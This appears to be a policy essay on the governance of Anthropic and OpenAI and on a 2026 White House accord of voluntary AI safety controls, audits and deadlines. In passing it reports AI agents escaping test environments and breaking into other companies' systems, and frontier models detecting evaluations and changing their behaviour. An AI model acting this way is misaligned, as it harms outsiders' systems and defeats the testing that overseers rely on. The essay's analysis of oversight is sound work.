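Anthropic's nominating committee, which limits the Trust's power over the board, does not have to be made up of independent directors. Nasdaq normally requires the directors who handle nominations to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has so much power over its board. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

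Suppose management wants to release a model, all seven directors attend, and a majority of those present decides. Sometimes the release needs the board's approval, such as when a Risk Report rests mainly on a marginal risk argument. More often it doesn't, and directors who object need four votes to pass a motion to halt it.

| Directors against the release | If the board must approve | If the board must vote to halt |
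|---|---|---|
| The Trust's three; the other four are in favour | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| The Trust's three; the seventh abstains | Held back | Goes ahead |
| The Trust's three and the seventh | Held back | Held back |
| The Trust's three and one whom shareholders elected | Held back | Held back |
| Two of the Trust's three and the seventh | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The Trust's three directors need a fourth vote to halt a release, which can come from the seventh director or from one of the three elected by shareholders. The shareholders' three also need a fourth vote, from the seventh director or one of the Trust's, to push a release through over the others' objections. Two directors from each side can also supply the four votes needed for either decision.

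If the seventh director abstains and the other six split three against three, a release that needs the board's approval is blocked, because three votes out of seven are not a majority, but a motion to halt a release fails for the same reason. An empty seventh seat would have much the same effect. If the Trust and the nominating committee could not agree on a candidate, the remaining six might split evenly, and any release that did not need the board's approval would go ahead. A long vacancy would therefore harm the founders less than it would harm the Trust.

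Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley whom Ortutay interviewed, draws a similar conclusion about the Trust. The trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the directors. If they disagree with the directors, they must go to the trouble of removing them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". The Trust can be sure of replacing only three directors.

The seventh director may still be the most independent person on the board, since the Trust cannot remove that director on its own and apparently the founders cannot either. Directors are also not obliged to vote as those who chose them would like. The Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), and he is now the lead independent director. He could vote against the trustees' wishes, and a director whom the founders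 elected might well vote for caution.

The seat count matters less for decisions that depend on a marginal risk argument, because the trustees must approve the Risk Report themselves and can refuse.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the operating company, and can replace them at any time. No founder has a block of votes like the one attached to Anthropic's Class F share. On paper, the Foundation therefore has more power to appoint directors than Anthropic's Trust does.

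But the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company consist largely of the same people. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (chief executive). All except Kolter also sit on the company's board. The Foundation later appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY to both boards.

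Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, so he attends its meetings only as a non-voting observer. The agreements also gave OpenAI a year from October 2025 to find a second director who would serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. It also put him on Kolter's committee.

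If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. Replacing that board would take six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano, the other two directors, both wanted this, they would need four of the nine to vote to replace a board they sit on.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, says directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards have dual loyalties. They must put the charity's mission first in one meeting and consider investors in the next. If they end up loyal mainly to the company, the group argues, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means almost nothing. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". OpenAI did not answer when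 the news site CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and the business moving together. This argument has some merit, since directors who serve on both bodies will hear about a planned release early. Under the terms that Delaware News (2025) published, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain (2026) still described this duty as the most important concession that the attorneys general obtained. Anthropic's directors have no such rule and must balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests.

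OpenAI's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If votes followed those stakes, the Foundation could not have blocked a removal by itself, but the other shareholders would have needed Microsoft's votes to remove a director the Foundation supported.

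### Where one founder controls the votes

A chief executive who holds most of a company's shareholder votes can choose the board that supervises management. Mark Zuckerberg has this power at Meta, where he is both chief executive and controlling stockholder. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public in June 2026.

A safety committee at either company could satisfy the Accord with members who neither work for the company nor do business with it, but they would serve only as long as the founder wanted. Their legal duties to the company would still matter somewhat, but a director who insisted on delaying an important model could expect to lose the seat at the next annual meeting.

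The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. This example concerns shareholders rather than directors, but it suggests that a minority can do little against a controlling vote until regulators or courts become involved.

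Anthropic's arrangement spreads control among seven founders, which is better than giving it to one, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three other founders to direct the Class F share. But the founders are close colleagues, and one of them is his sister. According to the company's filing, the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes can protect an expensive safety decision from impatient investors, but if the founders themselves are in a hurry, the structure relies on the Trust to protect it.

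### What trustees and directors can find out

Trustees and outside directors mostly learn about a model from the people who want to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given their overseers a right to ask for more. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic's trustees could request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Morley and colleagues list exceptions, such as confidential customer information and requests whose cost would clearly exceed their benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major corporate actions. At OpenAI, the Foundation is entitled to access to the company's research, models and employees.

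A right to request information is useful only to people who know what to request. OpenAI's board had full legal authority over the company at the end of 2022, yet Helen Toner, then a director, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Anthropic's Risk Report procedure is a great improvement on this, but directors and trustees still ordinarily learn of decisions after they are made.

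Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company with thousands of employees unless their committee has its own full-time staff and outside experts. Without them, it warns, the committee may become a "rubber stamp". The group wanted OpenAI to release any private documents that define the committee's role, including a September 2024 board resolution.

The critics' complaint about expertise is harder to assess. Neither of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee is an AI researcher. Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products safe before selling them, and he may notice a weak safety case sooner than an engineer would. But a director who cannot judge the quality of a test must rely on someone who can, usually someone who works for management.

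Christiano brings OpenAI's committee the technical knowledge that critics had asked for. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

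His career illustrates the trade-off between expertise and independence. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them have worked for the companies that build one. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay quotes, worries about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people who sincerely believe they are helping humanity may not ask the right questions. Outsiders are less likely to share the industry's assumptions but more likely to miss technical problems, so a committee probably needs both outsiders and people from the industry.

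Anthropic's stock market listing may help here. Gadinis expects public companies to disclose more because securities law requires it and investors keep asking. Most of the investors' questions will be about revenue, but some will be about safety, since delaying a model affects revenue.

### The power to stop a release

OpenAI's committee has the clearest legal power to stop a model. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns. The Delaware terms go further by letting the committee require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally permit release.

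Anthropic's trustees usually have to act through the board, which takes longer. They cannot dismiss the chief executive or order a pause, but they can replace their three directors, who must then win a fourth director's vote. This could work over several months in a dispute about the company's direction, but it is too slow to stop a release that is a week away.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

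In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal control over the company than its successor has. No shareholder could remove the board's members, who were three executives (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Toner, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley). On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave few details.

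Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. The board also looked outside OpenAI for a solution, and that month Dario Amodei rejected a proposal to merge the company with Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

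On one reading, a board's formal control of an AI company gives it little power over the people who supply the company's labour, money and computing power. OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Sam Altman, but carrying on without him would have left them running a company with almost no staff. Many employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

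Others blame the way the board acted. It warned Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, had no permanent successor ready and never gave the staff a full explanation. Directors who had documented their reasons and found a credible replacement might have kept more support. This explanation reflects less badly on boards in general, but it is hard to test, because a board that consults widely before dismissing a popular chief executive also gives him time to organise against it.

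Altman's supporters see the outcome as the correction of a mistake. Four unelected people had made a drastic decision about a company that many others depended on. On this view, the employees provided the accountability that the company's structure lacked. The law firm WilmerHale's review for OpenAI's new board gave this view some support. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

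WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former director Helen Toner later said, though, that Altman had withheld information for years and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dispute had a good deal to do with safety, because directors cannot supervise a company without reliable information.

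The readings are partly compatible, since the board could have handled the dismissal badly and also been too weak to sustain a well-handled one. The board needed only four votes to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out for a week without the staff's support, which is strong evidence that legal power is not sufficient.

The old board's failed dismissal of the chief executive is less directly relevant to whether OpenAI's committee could stop a single release. A three-month delay doesn't remove the staff's leader or wipe out the value of their shares, and some researchers may want it. The committee could therefore succeed in halting a release. But if management ignored the halt, the directors' last resort would again be to dismiss the chief executive.

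The same weakness could affect Anthropic. Its seven founders all left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. If the Trust's directors found a fourth vote to dismiss Amodei, they would have to consider whether the other founders would leave with him and how many employees would follow.

### Whether they would pay the price

Anthropic's board now faces more pressure not to delay a model. The company has just sold shares to the public in the largest offering on record, and the research firm PitchBook forecasts that 2027 will be the weakest year for the stock, according to The National. Employees and early investors will be free to sell their shares in stages that year, around the company's first earnings reports. If the board held back an important model in those months, it would annoy almost every shareholder.

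In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that it may put its mission first and make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such statements make it harder for shareholders to complain of surprise, but they are weak evidence about the board because the promise comes from the executive the board is supposed to restrain.

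Anthropic and OpenAI protect their overseers from financial temptation in opposite ways. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the company's shares rise, but its directors are allowed to weigh stockholders' financial interests against safety. OpenAI's directors are barred from considering money in safety decisions, but the Foundation that appoints them owned shares worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. Anthropic's approach seems cleaner for the trustees themselves, because they have no financial stake to ignore.

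Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a practical test of a board's willingness to pause a launch. Before the launch, the board should have the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills, customer contracts and executives' pay. If the company could not afford the delay, its power to pause is mostly theoretical. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release. Both measures are modest, and a board that had taken neither would be poorly prepared to decide quickly on a costly pause.

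Defenders of the Trust answer that it does not need to intervene often to be effective. Anthropic argued in 2023 that if a majority of directors know they are accountable to the trustees as well as to stockholders, they have a reason to balance the two from the start. On this view, a director who wants to keep the seat will consider what the trustees would think, and executives will avoid bringing the board a plan it would reject. A board that never blocks anything may therefore be working well.

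In much of corporate governance, shareholders rarely have to vote out a board for it to care about their opinion, because the threat of removal is enough. But the threat has to be believable. A director has little reason to fear trustees who would never hear about a dispute, and the founders have little reason to fear a Trust that can replace only three directors by itself. The threat became even less believable in 2023, when executives across the industry saw a board dismiss a chief executive and then take him back.

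The reply is also difficult to check from outside. A board would be silent if management had anticipated its objections, but also if the directors had none. Hastings's appointment shows that the trustees will use their power to elect directors, but this does not require the company to give anything up. Better evidence would be a record of plans that executives changed after a director or trustee objected, or a case in which the Trust replaced a director who had been too accommodating.

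## How governments endorse commitments without making law

President Trump signed the Accord alongside six executives, which gave their promises publicity and political weight but did not make them enforceable. Outsiders who cannot tell whether a board restrains its management therefore cannot count on the government's endorsement to do so. Governments had endorsed similar promises in 2023 and 2024.

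### What the signature does

When a government convenes rival AI companies, it presses them to agree on a text. If it also announces the result, the companies cannot easily deny later what they promised. A president who signs the text adds his prestige to it. None of this changes the companies' legal duties. In the United States, Congress passes statutes, and agencies issue regulations under powers that Congress has given them, so a president cannot create a new duty for a private company by signing its promise.

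Trump also issued an executive order on the day he signed the Accord. It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, as far as the law permits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Officials have to follow the order because the president can direct the executive branch, so it has more legal force than the companies' safety promises.

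A contract would go further than an endorsement because each side gives the other something, and either can sue if the other does not deliver. For example, a federal agency that buys an AI model could make an outside audit a condition of payment. Under the Accord, the government offers nothing in exchange for the companies' promises.

A regulator's formal approval is stronger still, because a company that needs approval cannot lawfully sell its product without it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 of them, about three-quarters in radiology. Manufacturers must provide evidence that a device is safe and effective. If problems appear later, the FDA can issue a recall, require new labelling or withdraw its authorisation.

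Rost judges accountability by whether an overseer can observe what a company does, whether a competent body can make the company justify it, and whether that body can impose consequences. He rates the FDA's accountability as strong, though he was the only rater. The Accord does less well by this test. Auditors would observe the company's controls and a board committee could demand explanations, but the committee belongs to the company it is supposed to judge, and nobody outside the company gains power to impose consequences.

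### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

President Biden announced the first White House commitments, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, on 21 July 2023. The seven companies promised to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), help outsiders report flaws, develop ways to label AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. They would also research risks to society and use AI on major social problems. More companies joined that September.

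The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not name anyone to check compliance.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the AI Seoul Summit, announced that 16 companies had agreed to a second set of commitments. This group was more international than the first and included Naver, G42, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each company was to produce a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, setting out the level at which risks would be intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level.

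The Seoul companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, though each company could set its own thresholds. Neither White House text contains such a strong promise. The arrangements for checking were weak, because companies had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their risks, and a company could comply by saying that none did.

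### The text of the Accord

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump posted its two pages, one of text and one of signatures, on Truth Social. The text begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signers then agree to four "layers of controls and audits", most of which The Western Journal quotes.

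| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | How dangerous a model can be before the company must act |
| Internal checking team | To empower a team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems | Whether the team is independent of the managers who want to release the model |
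| External auditor or evaluator | To work with an independent outsider who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended | Who qualifies, how often they check, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | To designate an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the staff and auditors and ensures that the company fixes any problems | What makes a committee independent, and whether it can stop a release |

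The promise about hacking is the most concrete. Mascellino links it to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had accessed systems outside the companies' test environments. The promise is also the hardest to keep, because the companies said they would "ensure" that such access does not happen, which, read literally, means a single incident would break it.

The third layer is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the outside assessor checks whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work as designed. Business Standard notes that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so good reports from six auditors could mean quite different things.

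Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies also promised to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle if they saw something going wrong during development. Dario Amodei discussed embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees, in an essay published earlier in September. But the clause that The Western Journal quotes mentions only an auditor or evaluator who carries out independent assessments, so a company could satisfy the Accord with an auditor who visits occasionally.

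The Accord also states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps", which would turn voluntary commitments into legal duties. This is weaker than the 2023 text, in which the companies expected regulations to replace their promises. The signers did not set a date, agree on what would trigger legislation or promise to support a bill, but they did commit to the four layers "regardless of whether this is required".

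The Accord has "no stated consequences" for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). It also does not expressly empower anyone to stop a release. A determined committee could argue that it cannot ensure a model is fixed unless it can hold the model back until then. Management could answer that the company can fix the model after releasing it.

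The signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Trump's signature would not be a reliable defence on its own if companies agreed to delay their models together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not give oil companies immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it. Safety standards are, however, much easier to defend than price-fixing.

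Several companies represented at the White House that day did not sign. Hindustan Times lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among the guests. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges. The Accord describes what "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models should do, but only the six signers promised to do it. Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy these models than train them, and that it is uncertain whether the deployers will adopt the Accord.

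The signers made directors responsible for the fourth layer, but did not make the promise conditional on a board's consent. Neither Business Standard's account of the layers nor CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions a board vote to adopt the text. A board that creates a committee specifically to carry out the Accord has arguably ratified the fourth layer by doing so. It would be harder to infer that the directors had also approved the other three layers, especially if they had never discussed them.

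### The June order and the Super Intelligence Force

In June 2026, three months before the Accord, Trump ordered a different kind of voluntary arrangement. According to Crowell & Moring, it lets the government examine frontier models before their public release, and Trump seemed to be reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. The order requires officials to set up the review, but companies can decline to take part. If they take part, officials learn something about the model itself, whereas the Accord's auditors report to the company's directors and the text does not require anyone to share the findings with the government.

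*Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), an anonymous blog post that is weak evidence by itself, describes a window of up to 30 days before release. It says the order directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting crimes committed with AI. It also says the White House cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised concerns about voluntary review.

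Companies apparently found the new system confusing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August officials invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House, where they would clarify how the government would treat frontier models. The government did not publish the rules. Secrecy makes sense for a classified hacking test, since a developer could train its model to pass a test it had seen. It is harder to justify for the review procedure, because outsiders then cannot tell what a company agreed to when it volunteered.

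Crowell & Moring think the Accord went "in the other direction" from the June order, towards lighter regulation. The two are legally similar, since a company can refuse either without penalty. But government review has one advantage over the Accord, because it lets people whom the company neither employs nor pays examine the model before its public release.

At the signing, Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Its heads are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task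 force*; Crowell & Moring). Crowell & Moring list two more leaders, Emil Michael from the Department of War and Scott Kupor from the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Trump told the Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. It must also consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that period began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, so the report should be ready by mid-February 2027. The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control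 and accountability".

The Force gained a practical role in carrying out the Accord at the December meeting with its signers, where the companies accepted their first dates. The Force can press a company for a date or an explanation, and a company that wants good relations with the White House has a reason to answer. But a presidential announcement cannot give a task force the power to fine companies, so its members would have to use the powers their own agencies already have.

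### The argument over voluntary pledges

Sacks defends the Accord mainly for its speed. In a post that Sanger quotes, he called it "far better than waiting years for some international agreement" that would probably never come. Sanger agrees that the wait would be long. When President Xi visited Washington in September, the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from both countries to start talking. The Biden administration had spent about 18 months getting China to agree to one sentence, which said that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

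The speed of the Accord is a better argument against waiting for a treaty than against passing a law. American states are already legislating without a treaty. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws on safety plans and incident reporting, including a requirement for safety audits in Illinois. A government could also accept a pledge now and legislate later.

Another argument is that federal regulation cannot keep up with new models, so the companies have to monitor themselves. According to Sanger, both White House pledges rested on this idea. Trump said of the executives, "They're really going to be policing each other". Rival developers probably understand each other's models better than most officials do, and they have a commercial reason to notice when a competitor cuts corners.

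Sanger replies that the companies' own warning systems have already failed. Over the summer, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, and developers discovered nearly all of these break-ins afterwards. He compares AI with industries that do not approve their own products. Drug companies need the FDA's permission, and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models they will build with it.

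The comparison with medicine is fair on incentives, but it depends on a regulator being able to judge the product. Rost notes that recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. An agency might therefore approve a model based on tests that the model had recognised. But a company's own testers and auditors have the same problem, so this is a reason to doubt all approvals rather than to prefer private ones.

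In a statement reproduced by The Western Journal, Mark Zuckerberg made the case for a common minimum, calling it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review. If all six companies pay for an auditor and a checking team, none loses money to a rival by doing so. But a minimum protects careful companies only if the others keep to it, and the Accord gives them no remedy if the others do not.

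Critics object mainly that companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) quotes Maurice Mitchell, who leads the progressive Working Families Party, as saying the public cannot trust such a rich industry to regulate itself. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that Biden followed the pledges with an executive order, since revoked, because his administration knew pledges alone would not be enough. He thinks the federal government will need to act again.

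At the White House, Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave the industry's usual answer: "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On this view, customers will punish an unsafe company, so the government does not have to. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, which no law required, gives this argument some support. The argument works best for harms to customers themselves. When a model breaks into a stranger's computers, the victim may never have bought anything from its developer, in which case they cannot punish it by switching to a competitor.

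The vagueness of the text is a separate problem, because a penalty would do little good if nobody could tell when it applied. Basu calls the pact "deliberately light-touch" and its reference to future laws vague. A defender could reply that one page signed after a lunch was never going to contain technical standards. The companies agreed to write those afterwards, and in December they accepted dates for some of the work. But they will also have to work under the standards they write, so they could agree on whatever all six already do, which would set a common minimum without making anyone safer.

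Critics also suspect that the pledge is meant to prevent legislation. Truthout reports that Trump dismissed calls for formal regulation while promoting the Accord, and Common Dreams says House Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress have introduced binding bills. Even the friendly Western Journal describes the Accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". Legislators who do not want to vote on a bill can now cite a text the president has signed.

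The Accord's defenders can point to its codification clause. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", according to Basu, and Common Dreams attributes the same phrase to Zuckerberg. In late October, Crowell & Moring noted that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. A pledge can help such a bill, because companies that have accepted a measure voluntarily will find it harder to call it unworkable. A company that supported the four layers in September but opposed a law requiring them would have to explain why. The signers' lobbying should show whether the Accord does more to help or hinder legislation.

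### What "morally binding" can mean

When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding in any way, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." This cannot mean a court or agency could enforce the Accord. But people have a moral obligation to keep their promises, and the signers made theirs in public after negotiating over the future of a dangerous technology.

The strength of the obligation depends partly on who received the promise, because the recipient can normally release the person who made it. If the executives made their promise to Trump, he could excuse them, and if they made it only to each other, they could agree to drop it. The phrase "a safe future for everyone" in the text suggests that they owe it to the public, in which case neither the president nor the six companies can waive it on everyone's behalf.

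It is also unclear who is morally bound by the Accord. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, but he might leave, and his successor would not have promised anything. The text commits the companies too, so a new president of OpenAI could not reasonably treat the Accord as Brockman's private promise, but people tend to feel less bound by a promise that somebody else made.

A promise creates a clear moral obligation only if its wording is clear. If another model breaks into an outside system, critics can say that its developer broke its promise. They will find it harder to accuse a company of lacking "robust" controls, because people could honestly disagree about what "robust" requires.

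CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump also called the Accord "almost like a constitution". The comparison is misleading because a constitution sets up institutions and lets some of them overrule others, whereas the Accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls. Trump also did not say who should answer for a serious failure. When a journalist asked who should be held accountable if AI agents commit a crime, he replied that the technology was now called "SI", according to Truthout.

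The executives would have had a duty not to endanger people even if they had never gone to the White House, and Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, have the same duty. The six signers also promised particular measures, so a signer that never hires an auditor will have broken its word even if none of its models does any harm.

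## Commitments met late or in part

The six companies that signed the Accord promised to hire outside auditors but did not say when. The White House and the signers set the first dates on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Until then, a company without an auditor could have been choosing one carefully, delaying the hire or ignoring the promise.

### Judging lateness without a date

When a contract sets no deadline, courts usually allow a reasonable time for the task. The same rule is a fair way to judge a public promise like the Accord, even though the Accord is not a contract.

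The four layers of the Accord take very different amounts of time to put in place. A board can create a committee in a day, and OpenAI already has one. A large developer can start an internal checking team with people who already test its models, though it may need months to recruit more. Hiring an auditor requires negotiating access to closely guarded secrets. OpenAI took 65 days to go from Sam Altman's public promise to agreements with four outside assessors. Technical controls that reliably keep models out of other people's computers could take years, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

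By this standard, a company is slow if its committee has not met after four months, but not obviously slow if it has no auditor after three. Unfinished technical controls are poor evidence of bad faith.

The danger of a delay matters as well as the difficulty of meeting the commitment. The signers promised these controls after models had broken into other companies' systems, so each month of delay leaves outsiders at risk. A developer may need a year to build good controls, but that does not excuse releasing its riskiest models during that year as if the controls already existed.

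Preparation and stalling can look the same from outside for weeks. A company preparing to meet a commitment usually starts with what it controls, such as naming the person in charge, setting a budget and passing a board resolution. Its list of unfinished tasks gets shorter, and it can explain what is holding up the rest. A stalling company tends to dwell on what depends on others, and its target gets smaller or vaguer. These signs are only a rough guide, because a badly organised company can show the signs of stalling while doing its best.

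At least one signer, OpenAI, acted before it had a deadline, signing with its assessors on 16 November, 48 days after the Accord. The government was also responsible for some of the wait. Its Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on day 16 and told AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force and the signers took another seven weeks to agree on dates, but signers didn't need the government's help to announce their own.

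### The December dates

The White House statement, which CNA quotes, is firmer about some items than others. The days in this table count from the signing.

| Item | Due | How firm | What could still be missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 (day 93) | Agreed | Any power over the managers who release models |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 (day 93) | Agreed | An audit |
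| Announce a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 (day 93) | Agreed | The controls |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 (day 124) | Committed | Evidence that the controls meet them |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (day 124) | "Will aim to" | Any decision by the committee |

The third item sets a deadline for announcing a timeline for the controls, not for implementing them. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the commitment most fully, as "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". A signer could therefore meet the deadline by publishing a timeline on 31 December that ends in 2029.

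The weakest wording oddly applies to the committee meeting, which is probably the easiest item on the list. The companies' representatives may have been trying to be accurate, since they can hire staff and auditors on their own authority but cannot commit independent directors to a meeting. A less generous explanation is that the companies wanted room to miss the date. A board could settle the question quickly by scheduling the meeting.

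The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing the deadlines as firm and saying the companies "must" hold the committee meeting. If a committee had not met, its readers would wrongly conclude on 1 February that the company had broken a promise.

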